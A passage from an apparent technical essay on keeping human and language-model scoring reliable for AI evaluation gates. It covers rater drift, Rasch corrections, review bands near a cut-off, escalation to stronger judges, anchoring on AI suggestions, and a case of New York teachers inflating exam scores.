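$$z = \frac{s_{j2} - s_{j1}}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}}$$

If a scorer's severity rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2, $z$ is about 1.8. That is just below the usual threshold of 2, so the team should collect more scores before drawing a conclusion.

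None of this works unless scorers score some of the same outputs. Suppose Ann and Ben score different sets, and Ann's scores are lower. If we add the same number to Ann's severity and to the quality of every output in her set, the two changes cancel and the formula predicts the same scores. We therefore can't tell from the data whether Ann is stricter or her outputs are worse. If Ann and Ben both score some of the same outputs, the difference in their scores on those outputs measures the difference in their severity. If Ben and Carla also have some outputs in common, the team can compare Ann with Carla through Ben, so not every pair of scorers needs to share outputs.

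The same algebra applies to time. If we add a constant to every scorer's severity in June and to the quality of every output from June, the predictions don't change. Even if every scorer scores all of June's outputs, we can't tell from their scores whether they have all become stricter together. To detect that, we need them to also score some outputs in June that people scored in an earlier period.

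The time term can also miss individual changes. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford tested a Rasch-based method on simulated data in which they knew which scorers had changed. The method usually found scorers who had started to bunch their scores in the middle or at the extremes, if the effect was at least moderate. It detected practice or fatigue effects more than half the time only when they were very large. False alarms were close to the expected rate.

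A newer model, presented in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026), accounts for the order of scoring. One term captures how the quality of the previous item affects the current score. Another captures whether each scorer gets better or worse at telling good work from bad during the session, which an estimate of average severity would miss. A team can use such a model only if it has recorded the order in which each person scored the items, so it should log that from the start.

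### How much exam markers drift

Exam boards have more experience keeping human scorers steady than AI developers do. In the summer of 2008, people marking England's national writing test for 14-year-olds regularly received check scripts that a panel of experts had already given a "true" mark. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a report for the National Assessment Agency, compares the markers' marks with the experts' over the marking period.

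Most changes in average severity were too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was the shorter of two writing tasks. On the first check, experienced markers were 0.4 marks too strict on average, and new markers 0.9. By the fifth check, the experienced markers had become a quarter of a mark more lenient and the new markers half a mark. Both groups had moved closer to the experts, but the same essay would probably have got a slightly better mark late in the season than early in it. A top-k gate would then favour the late items, as it does when a judge model changes partway through a pool.

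Drift in ordinary marking may have been larger. The markers knew that the agency was monitoring them and that they could lose their jobs if they did badly, and the data include only the check scripts.

*Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019) followed scoring over three consecutive administrations of a large testing programme. According to Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and scorers became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on students' final scores was less than one point on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a test-scoring company, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

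These results suggest that drift among trained markers is usually small, but they may understate the problem for AI work. A student's final score combines many questions, so drift on one question matters little, while a single score often decides whether a training example is kept. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also point out that testing organisations use large pools of trained scorers, many of whom are committed to the work long term. AI developers often hire from crowdsourcing sites or bring in experts for temporary projects. Two or three unusual scorers in a small pool can affect a large share of the labels.

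### Which remedies have been tested

A common way to keep markers steady is to hide expert-scored items, or *seeds*, among the ordinary ones. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, if a marker's scores on the seeds differ too much from the experts', an exam programme may retrain the marker, have the work re-scored or dismiss the marker.

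It is harder to show that any of this reduces drift. The English markers moved closer to the true marks while they were receiving check scripts, but there was no comparison group without checks, so they might have improved through practice alone.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods of scoring for the Golden State Examination, a school exam in California. During the scoring, they sent feedback to the table leaders, who interpreted it and passed it on to the raters. The raters drifted towards the average severity, but the planned comparison between feedback and a control condition failed, so we can't tell from this study whether feedback works. Hoskens and Wilson thought the comparison failed because of contamination among the table leaders, which presumably means that the feedback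 also influenced tables that were not supposed to get it.

Without a control group, feedback can easily look more effective than it is. Suppose half the variation between scorers in one week's severity estimates is noise. If a team retrains the scorers who looked strictest that week, those scorers' estimates will on average move halfway back to the mean the following week, even if the retraining did nothing.

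| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Seeds with known scores | Common practice. English markers improved during checks, but without a control group |
| Feedback on severity | A planned controlled comparison failed |
| Retraining, re-scoring or dismissal after poor results on seeds | Common practice, with no controlled comparison in these studies |
| Splitting one school's scripts among markers | QCA proposed it but had not tested it |
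| Re-scoring items from earlier periods | Common practice. It measures a shared drift but doesn't prevent it |

AI teams are well placed to run the missing experiment because scoring software can send feedback to each person separately, without a table leader. The team could randomly choose which of the scorers with poor results get feedback immediately and which get it two weeks later, then compare the groups on new seeds. Until someone does this, seeds are better justified for finding bad scores than for improving scorers.

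Seeds should look like ordinary items, because people may try harder when they know they are being checked. Repeated tests also produce false alarms, as they do with anchors. At the 5% level, about one steady scorer in 20 will fail each week by chance.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging any scorer below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th on severity or on use of the scale. Because this rule flags a fixed percentage of scorers, in a large pool it will always flag someone, even if everyone is doing well, and it will flag no more people than usual if the entire pool becomes too lenient. Comparing scorers' ratings with known scores avoids both problems.

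Re-scoring old items is the best check for a shift that all scorers share. Suppose a team's scorers gave 100 outputs an average of 6.8 in March. In June, the team mixes those outputs, unlabeled, with the new ones, and they now average 7.1. If the new candidates score 0.5 points higher than March's candidates did, about 0.3 points of that gain comes from more lenient scoring and 0.2 from better work. The check works even if the original scorers have left, because it compares the March team's standard with the June team's.

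### How a new reviewer hid an improvement

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) shows the effect of a changing team of reviewers. The study analysed 2,611 video interviews from March to August 2026 that an AI agent held with job applicants for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers watched the recordings in 14 batches and scored nine aspects, including the length of pauses, the structure of the conversation and whether the video froze. Reviewer A worked on every batch and was the only reviewer until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each later batch, and reviewer C scored part of one batch.

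The batch an interview came from explained only 1.4% of the variation in its overall score. Adding the reviewer raised this to 16.2%. Within the same batches, reviewer B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A's.

This difference hid nearly all of the agent's apparent improvement. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but after adjustment for the reviewers, it rose by 0.102. Reviewer A's scores alone rose by 0.124 a month, so the rise doesn't depend on the adjustment. In the batch of 10 August, reviewer B scored 112 of 260 recordings (43%), which alone lowered the average by about $0.43 \times 0.79 = 0.34$ standard deviations.

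A single correction for each reviewer would not have been enough, because the gap between reviewers varied by question. Reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter on pauses but only 0.13 stricter on the structure of the conversation, and the two reviewers agreed on whether the video froze. They differed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. A rubric that gave a limit in seconds might have removed much of the gap. Reviewer B was also less likely to report a critical failure, by 2.2 percentage points within the same batches, so calling this reviewer "strict" would be misleading.

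The gap between the two reviewers also varied between 0.53 and 0.90 standard deviations across batches, more than chance would explain. Zhang and Esposito consider a constant correction good enough for trends over several months, but not for judging a single batch.

They also acknowledge that if both reviewers' standards had drifted together, the result would look like a change in the agent. That possibility matters most for the largest jump in the adjusted scores, 0.34 standard deviations between the batches of 21 May and 1 June. The firm recorded no new release of the agent in the preceding seven weeks. Zhang and Esposito suggest a delayed effect of the last release, an unrecorded change to the system or a change in who was being interviewed. But the jump also came just after reviewer A stopped working alone. The gap between the reviewers hardly changed, so both must have raised their scores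 by similar amounts. They may have seen better interviews, or discussed the rubric and agreed to be more lenient.

Evidence from outside the reviews supports a real improvement. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. The fall is consistent with the rise in scores but can't confirm its size, because the applicants also changed over the summer and some may be more willing to complain than others.

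Re-scoring some old recordings would have tested the shared drift directly. If the difference between two scores for the same recording has a standard deviation of 0.9 (an assumption, since no reviewer in the study scored a recording twice), re-scoring about 55 recordings, a small addition to the 2,611, would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.34.

### Researchers who scored the same idea twice

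In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one idea from a recent paper in the participant's field. After a median of 23 days, each person rated another set of AI ideas and the same human idea again, without being told beforehand that it would be repeated.

The repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time, on a scale from 0 to 10. This is weak evidence of a general drift, despite the paper's title, because the 95% interval includes zero (−0.12 to 1.01). The evidence that individual people scored inconsistently was much clearer. A correlation-like measure of agreement between the two ratings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect, and one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident the change wasn't noise.

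The study also looked for causes but found no detectable effect on the repeated idea's score from the quality of the ideas just before it, the time of day, or the number of days between ratings. With only one repeated idea per person, the study could easily have missed modest effects.

Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to tune an AI system that selected ideas. Its new selections scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. To account for drift, they then subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea, which turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points.

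That conclusion is too strong. The interval for the corrected result runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it includes the original gain of 0.29. Subtracting one noisy score from each person's result adds a lot of noise. Based on the paper's figures, the change in one person's score for the repeated idea had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Detecting an average shift of 0.44 with 80% probability would therefore take about 200 repeated scores, not 63. A team that copies this design should have each person re-score several items.

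### Correcting scores afterwards

When scorers differ in severity, a team can try to change the scorers or correct their scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried correcting scores in an older OpenAI dataset, in which 15 trained people rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly different language models. Agreement between scorers was modest, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31 to 0.50. Three scorers tended to be lenient and three severe, and one of the severe scorers also stuck to the middle of the scale.

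T5 had the highest raw average score of the language models. After the Rasch correction, two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. The scorers for one of the two had been unusually severe.

The example shows that corrections can change which model a team selects, but not that the new ranking is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who describe their results as a proof of concept, fitted the Rasch model to each source separately and could not get a version with a source term to work. Separate fits don't automatically have the same zero point, so a quality of 1.2 for one source may not mean the same as 1.2 for another. The correction also uses one severity per scorer for each source, with no time term, so it corrects fixed differences between scorers but not drift.

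Feedback and statistical correction can interfere with each other. If a team tells a strict scorer in May to be more generous, and then adjusts that person's scores using a single severity estimate for January to June, it will correct the early scores too little and the later ones too much. After any retraining, the team should estimate the scorer's severity again, as it would for a new version of a language-model judge.

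The same model can also place people and language models on one scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. They fixed the comments' scores and the difficulty of the questions at the values from the human ratings and estimated only how language models differed. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less likely to call a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52 with a general capability index). A team that replaced its judge with a more capable one might therefore see fewer comments flagged. But the scale depends on the human ratings that define it, so if those are collected anew every month, a change in the human raters could look like a change in the models.

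### How many people should score each item

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between scoring more items and getting more scores for each. Suppose $R$ people share the work equally, $N$ items get $K$ scores each, and the team wants the average quality of one candidate's output. Roughly, the variance of that average is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NK}$$

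where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance in quality between items, $\sigma_s^2$ the variance in severity between scorers, and $\sigma_e^2$ the noise in a single score. The middle term depends only on the number of people. The table uses 1,000 scores, with invented standard deviations of 1 for quality, 0.5 for severity and 0.6 for noise.

| Items × scores per item | Scorers | Standard error of the average |
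|---|---|---|
| 200 × 5 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 5 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 20 | 0.12 |

Quadrupling the number of scorers halves the error, but having the same five people score five times as many items barely reduces it. If the same people score two candidates, and each person scores an equal share of both, how harshly they score largely cancels out in the comparison, and the number of items matters more.

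*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise reports that scoring $n$ documents once consistently gives more stable system rankings than scoring half as many twice.

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They simulated human ratings based on five real datasets about toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensive language, with two AI models, one slightly worse than the other. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the usual three to five raters per item were often too few to detect the difference reliably, and more than ten were generally needed to capture the range of opinion. About 1,000 ratings could be enough, but only if they were divided well between the number of items and the number of raters per item.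 An earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer per item on the same budget.

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what each one measures. A team that wants to know what share of people find a joke offensive, say 40%, can't learn this from three ratings. The Decoder reports that using many items with a few raters each works better when the team only wants to know how often a model matches the majority.

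Those simulations treated every rating as independent, although in practice one person rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the exercise with real ratings and kept track of who gave them. On a set of toxic comments in which the same people rated each batch of 20, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in majority-vote accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, the difference in accuracy was still significant with 5,000 ratings, but the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. A team that ignores who scored what will therefore be too confident in its comparisons.

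The best number of scores per item also varied between datasets. For majority-vote accuracy, Pandita and colleagues found that one score per item was enough for the toxic comments, but the chatbot conversations needed 40. Both figures apply when the difference between models is fairly large, with 30% of the worse model's responses being random.

The number of scores a gate needs per item depends on what the team is selecting. To compare two checkpoints, the team can have many people score many outputs once each, with every person scoring outputs from both checkpoints. To decide whether to keep a particular training example, it needs multiple scores for that example, because scoring other examples won't average out the errors on this one. Anchors should get the most scores per item because the team reuses them, so a mistake in an anchor's score affects every later calibration.

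A team should also use some of its scores to check the scorers. With 1,000 scores a month, it might have 700 new items scored once and another 100 scored by two people each. The remaining 100 scores could go to old items, including some that experts have scored, mixed in without marking them as old. The double-scored items measure differences between scorers, and the old items show whether the whole group has shifted. If the difference between two scores for the same item has a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 old items give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.3 points. No study has tested this split, and a team whose scorers change often should probably have more items scored twice.

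## Human review of decisions near the cut-off

Human scores cost far more than scores from a language model, so a team should use them for the decisions that the judge is most likely to get wrong. Most of these are near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 70, an error of three points can change the decision on a candidate that deserves a 69, but not on one that deserves a 50. A *review band* is a range of scores around the cut-off, and a person must decide on any candidate whose score falls in it.

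### Setting the width of the band

Suppose the cut-off is 70, the judge's scores are normally distributed with mean 65 and SD 10, and the judge's error has an SD of 4. The team can estimate the error SD from its anchors by subtracting the human score from the judge's score on each anchor, removing the average difference by calibration, and taking the SD of what remains. This estimate also includes errors in the human scores, so it will be somewhat too high unless several people scored each anchor.

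A candidate's score $x$ is partly luck, so its true quality is on average closer to the mean than the score is:

$$E[q \mid x] = \mu + \left(1 - \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_x^2}\right)(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean score, $\sigma_x$ the SD of the scores and $\sigma_e$ the SD of the error. With these numbers, a candidate that scores 75 has an expected quality of $65 + 0.84 \times 10 = 73.4$, give or take about 3.7 points. The chance that its true quality is below 70 is about 18%. The same calculation for other scores shows how the errors cluster:

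| Judge's score | Decision | Chance that the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Fail | 0.6% |
| 65 | Fail | 9% |
| 69 | Fail | 33% |
| 71 | Pass | 50% |
| 75 | Pass | 18% |
| 80 | Pass | 2% |

The passes are riskier than the fails because most candidates in this pool are below the cut-off. A candidate that scores 71 is more likely to deserve a 69 than a 73.

One way to set the band is to limit the chance of a wrong decision that nobody reviews. A normal error exceeds 1.645 SDs in a given direction 5% of the time, so the team can use

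$$70 \pm 1.645 \times 4$$

or 63.4 to 76.6. A candidate that deserves to fail then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above the band, and one that deserves to pass has at most a 5% chance of scoring below it.

With this band, people review about 44% of candidates. Out of 10,000 candidates, the judge alone would decide about 1,150 wrongly, and all but about 60 of those are in the band. With a narrower band of one SD on each side (66 to 74), people would review only 28% of candidates, but the band would contain 79% of the errors instead of 95%.

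If all of the judge's error is noise that changes from run to run, averaging three independent runs reduces the error SD from 4 to 2.3. The band then narrows to 66.2–73.8, and about 26% of candidates need review. But in Sunkavalli's essay audit, nearly two thirds of the comparable variance came from judges' lasting views of particular essays, which repeated runs don't change. If the judge's error had the same mix, three runs would reduce the SD only to 3.5, and 39% of candidates would still need review. The team should therefore measure the error of the averaged scores on its anchors instead of dividing the single-run SD by the square root of three.

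### Checking a sample from outside the band

The review band catches errors only while the estimate of the judge's error it is based on stays accurate. Suppose the judge becomes 5 points more lenient and the team doesn't notice. Candidates that used to score 72 now score 77, which is above the band, so no reviewer sees them. Out of 10,000 candidates, the number that pass without review rises from about 1,230 to 2,550, and the number of those that deserve to fail rises from about 30 to 380.

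People should therefore also review a random sample from outside the band. About 3 in 100 automatic passes were wrong before the shift, and about 15 in 100 are wrong after it, so a sample of 100 automatic passes would usually reveal the change. The team needs a separate sample of automatic fails, because a judge that has become stricter moves good candidates below the band. Even if all 100 decisions in a sample are right, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

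### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Uncertain cases can go to a stronger model before they go to a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a cheap judge and accepts its verdict only if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model's confidence is high enough, the system gives no verdict. A team could send those cases to people.

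The judges in this work compare two responses, so doubt can't be measured by how close a score is to a cut-off. Asking a judge for its confidence works badly because the answer is usually too high. Jung and colleagues instead show the judge a few preferences from one human annotator, ask for its verdict, and repeat this with examples from other annotators. Confidence is high when the verdicts match. With GPT-4 on one dataset, this method reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement with humans from about 22 percentage points to 10.

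The method then chooses the confidence threshold, using a few hundred comparisons that people have already judged. It starts with a strict threshold and loosens it gradually. At each step, it counts how often people disagree with the verdicts the judge would give and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate. It stops before that limit exceeds the allowed rate $\alpha$. For example, if people disagree with 14 of 200 verdicts (7%), the 90% upper limit is just under 10%. With 15 disagreements, the limit would be above 10%, and a team with an allowed rate of 10% would have to keep the stricter threshold.

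The result is a guarantee that

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{judge gives a verdict}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee can fail if the calibration sample is unrepresentative by chance, but the team chooses the maximum probability of such a failure, which was 10% in these experiments.

Jung and colleagues tested it on 1,000 random splits of each dataset. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the system gave a verdict on 56% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of the splits. When they chose GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without the safety margin, GPT-4 gave a verdict on slightly more comparisons (58%) but met the target in fewer than half of the splits. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the full system gave a verdict on 63% and again met the target in 91% of the splits. When GPT-4 judged every conversation,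 it agreed with people only about 78% of the time.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration comparisons and the new ones come from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested one violation of this assumption by calibrating on responses from some models and testing on responses from others. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. This is reassuring for a gate that has to assess new models, but the test didn't change the judges. If a provider updates a judge, the team has to calibrate again, because the old threshold was set for the previous version. The guarantee also applies to the average over all accepted verdicts, so agreement could be much lower on one kind of work.

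*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with recent models. JEV is a cheap commercial judge that returns only a probability for each possible verdict. When the probability of its preferred verdict was below 0.9, the comparison went to GPT-6 Astra, which judged it without seeing JEV's answer. Of 1,610 comparisons, 31.5% went to GPT-6 Astra, including 85% of those JEV got wrong. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much.

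The same rule for choosing thresholds failed with a different second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule selected a threshold of 0.7 from 96 comparisons, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions. On new JudgeBench questions, the combination was 4.8 percentage points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. In a later live test on two new kinds of work, Li and colleagues used 100 labelled comparisons from each and required a safety margin like Jung's. The combination then matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but sent 74% of the comparisons to GPT-6.

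A judge's confidence is a poor guide to its errors when something consistently misleads it. When the worse answer was written more elaborately, JEV was wrong in 26 of the 151 comparisons where its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95. When the two answers had matching styles, it was wrong in 7 of 136. On long prose with no reference text, its confidence didn't predict its errors. A stronger judge can't correct errors that it also makes. GPT-6 was also wrong on 15 of the 75 JudgeBench comparisons that JEV got wrong.

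Some uncertainty comes from missing facts, which a search can find more cheaply than a person can. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web for evidence and judges the case again, and only cases that remain uncertain go to human review.

The cases that remain will be hard for people too. In Jung's chatbot data, on average, 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on comparisons that the system judged, but only 82% did on those it declined to judge. A single reviewer may not be enough. If a reviewer's error has an SD of 4, like the judge's, replacing the judge's score with the reviewer's gains nothing on average, but averaging the two scores would help if their errors are independent.

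### Reviewers who see the machine's score first

Averaging helps less if the reviewer has seen the judge's score, because the reviewer may move their own score towards it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled the themes of quotations from community discussions. Five people read each quotation. Without help, the majority chose about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested, compared with 81–87% when the suggestions were on the screen.

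People should score anchors without seeing the judge's scores, because seeing them can influence their own. In one experiment, people labelled quotations by theme, either unaided or with GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and unnecessary labels) was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The suggestions didn't save time, although the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about each quotation. The themes were open to interpretation, so the experiment shows that the assisted labels were not independent of GPT-4's, but not that they were worse.

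*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters if people see an AI's advice before or after making their own judgment, in a task with a right answer. Participants read witness statements and decided whether defendants were guilty, with help from a fictitious AI system. In the first experiment, the system was right about two defendants and wrong about the third. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before making their own judgment. Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there see its assessment first and then confirm or change it. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, even though fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

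A larger experiment also measured the possible downside of judging first. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations matched the answers of an expert panel and half contained a deliberate mistake. One group recorded an answer, saw the recommendation and could then revise the answer. A second group saw the recommendation from the start.

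| Recommendation | Correct answers, judging first | Correct answers, seeing the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Correct | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging before seeing the AI's advice helped considerably when the advice was wrong. When the advice was right, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance, although the data don't rule out moderate harm from judging first. People who saw misleading advice before judging did worse than a third group that had no AI help, while those who judged first did about as well as that group.

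Seeing the recommendation afterwards still influenced people. In the group that judged first, 10.3% of answers changed from right to wrong when the recommendation was misleading, and 19.5% changed from wrong to right when it was correct. A team can use both opinions without this influence by having software combine the two scores. If reviewers see the judge's score later, for example to discuss a large disagreement, the team should keep their original scores and use only those to measure the judge's accuracy.

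People are not especially good at spotting a machine's worst mistakes. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants could adjust an algorithm's predictions of other people's performance. They adjusted 64% of the predictions with smaller errors but only 60% of those that were off by at least 26 percentile points, and they adjusted the worse predictions by less. Warnings can help, but not reliably. In the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, warnings reduced people's tendency to copy an AI system's bias, but in the third, people still followed wrong suggestions while the suggestions were on the screen.

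Reviewers may take longer when the model's answer is hidden. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labelled the emotions in short texts. When they couldn't see the model's labels, their agreement with each other and with the model fell only slightly, and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore let them see the labels for the rest of the project. With only two annotators, this is weak evidence that anchoring on the model's labels is harmless. The extra time matters, but it seems worth spending at a gate, since a reviewer who mostly repeats the judge's score adds little.

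### Problems that don't lower the judge's score

A review band doesn't help catch a fault that the judge doesn't penalise, because the fault doesn't lower the candidate's score into the band. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Rwanda. Six local clinicians and five language models used 11 criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, to rate about 3,000 answers to medical questions from community health workers. One criterion was whether an answer avoided bias based on age, gender, ethnicity or similar characteristics. The models gave nearly every answer a perfect score on this criterion, while the clinicians raised concerns about some.

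A review band on that criterion would have sent almost nothing to human reviewers. Combining the five models didn't help, since they all missed the same thing. A random sample could have revealed the problem. If 2% of answers contain a fault that the judge always misses, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. But the reviewers need to score every criterion, not just the ones where the judge's score was uncertain.

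The models also differed from the clinicians on most of the other criteria. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest of the individual models, with equivalent scores on four of the 11. GPT-5 was stricter than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight. The best weighted combination of models matched the clinicians on five. The models date from 2025, and Williams and colleagues used a simple prompt without local medical guidelines, so a newer model or one given more information might do better.

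The clinicians weren't a perfect standard either. They favoured answers written by other clinicians more strongly than any model favoured answers from its own family. The study doesn't show whether this was bias or whether the human answers were better in ways that the models missed. When clinicians' scores differed by more than one point, they discussed them until the scores were closer. The researchers didn't record how the scores changed, so it's unclear whether the concerns about bias were there from the start or emerged in discussion.

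Each human rating cost about $9.17, and each model rating cost at most about 12 cents. At those prices, human review of 44% of 10,000 candidates would cost about $40,000. Running the judge three times on every candidate would add about $2,400, but would reduce the cost of human review to about $24,000 if the judge's errors were all random.

### How New York teachers raised marks just below the pass mark

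Human review near a cut-off can also introduce bias. New York's high-school Regents examinations are marked from 0 to 100, and the main pass marks were 55 and 65. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school marked the exams. In mathematics and science, the rules required teachers to re-mark any exam that scored from 60 to 64, but not those that scored from 65 to 69.

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined 1.6 million New York City exams taken between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks and used it to estimate how many students should have scored just below and just above each pass mark. Far fewer students than expected had scored just below, and far more had scored just above. They estimate that teachers had inflated about 44% of the scores in the affected range, or nearly 6% of all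 exams.

Re-marking only the narrow fails makes any gate more lenient, even with honest markers. But honest re-marking would have spread the new scores above and below the pass mark. In mathematics and science, where teachers could add single points, almost all of the excess scores were exactly 55 or 65, the two pass marks. The teachers seem to have looked for just enough points to let a student pass.

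Teachers inflated scores even without a financial reason to do so. Inflation was at least as common before the state and city began to rate schools by their results. In an experiment that offered some schools bonuses for good results, those schools inflated 41% of scores near the pass marks and the others inflated 44%. Dee and colleagues suggest that teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. Inflation also persisted over the years mainly where the same teachers stayed, so it seems to have been partly a habit of particular groups of markers.

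Newspapers reported the pattern in February 2011. In May, the state banned schools from re-marking exams just below the pass mark. Some schools moved to central marking by teachers from other schools in 2012, and the rest followed by June 2013. The table shows the estimated share of scores near the 65 mark that teachers inflated.

| June exams | Schools with central marking from 2012 | Other schools |
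|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | None detectable | None detectable |

The ban probably caused much of the first fall, but the publicity may have contributed. The evidence for central marking is stronger, because both groups of schools were under the same ban and the same public attention in 2012. The city didn't assign schools to the two groups at random, but the groups had similar earlier results. Dee and colleagues point out that no school had central marking without the ban, so central marking might not have been enough by itself.

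### Rules for a fair review

The Regents teachers knew the student, the score and the pass mark, but reviewers of AI models and data don't need the equivalent facts. The software can mix cases from both sides of the cut-off with the random sample from outside the band, and show reviewers only the work and the rubric. A reviewer then can't assume that a case is borderline or tell which side of the cut-off it fell on. As in other blinded scoring, reviewers give only a score and a program applies the cut-off.

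Narrow passes should get the same review as narrow fails, with the same number of reviewers and the same right to a second opinion. If one kind of mistake is more serious, the team can widen the review band on the side of the cut-off where that mistake occurs. For instance, a team filtering out harmful training examples might review more of the passes. The team should base the width on how serious each mistake is, not on disappointment with a particular result.

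Reviewers should record a reason for each score, with the passage that supports it, before they learn the judge's score or the outcome. The team should also store each reviewer's name and original score. The Regents data didn't identify the markers, which made it hard to find out who was inflating scores and why. Stored names also let the team check whether reviewers' own standards are drifting.

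The cut-off, the band and the rule for settling disagreements should all be in writing before anyone sees the scores. On the Regents exams, for example, two teachers marked each essay from 1 to 4. If the marks were one point apart, the student received the average, and if the marks were further apart, a third teacher marked the essay. A rule like this works for AI candidates as long as it depends only on the difference between the scores and not on whether the candidate is about to fail.

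The team can also use Dee and colleagues' method to check its own reviewers. With a cut-off of 70 and a large pool of candidates, reviewers should give about as many 69s as 70s. If they give far fewer 69s than 70s, they have probably learned where the cut-off is.

Some of these rules also apply when the developer of a frontier model decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. If test results are close to the threshold, people have to weigh the evidence, and they usually know that one answer could delay a release. With only one candidate, the developer can't hide it in a mixed queue or look for a gap in the distribution of scores. But before testing, the developer can write down what would count as crossing the threshold. It can also ask several people, including some from outside the company, to record their verdicts and reasons separately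 before discussing them. If a finding that the model has crossed the threshold leads to a second review, a finding that it narrowly hasn't should lead to one too.

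## When the candidates change under a fixed judge

A judge's high scores can become less reliable even if the team freezes the rubric, pins the judge's version and confirms every month that its scores on old items haven't changed. The judge's accuracy depends on the candidates it scores, and the team measured that accuracy on one set of candidates, which each round of selection replaces. The new candidates descend from those the judge scored highest, including some that it overrated.

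### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a team writes several versions of an agent's prompt, has a judge score each one and keeps the best. The true quality of the versions has an SD of 3 points, and the judge's errors have an SD of 4 and are unrelated to quality. The scores then have an SD of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. If $m_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1, the winner scores on average $5m_n$ points above the mean of all versions. The judge overstates its quality by

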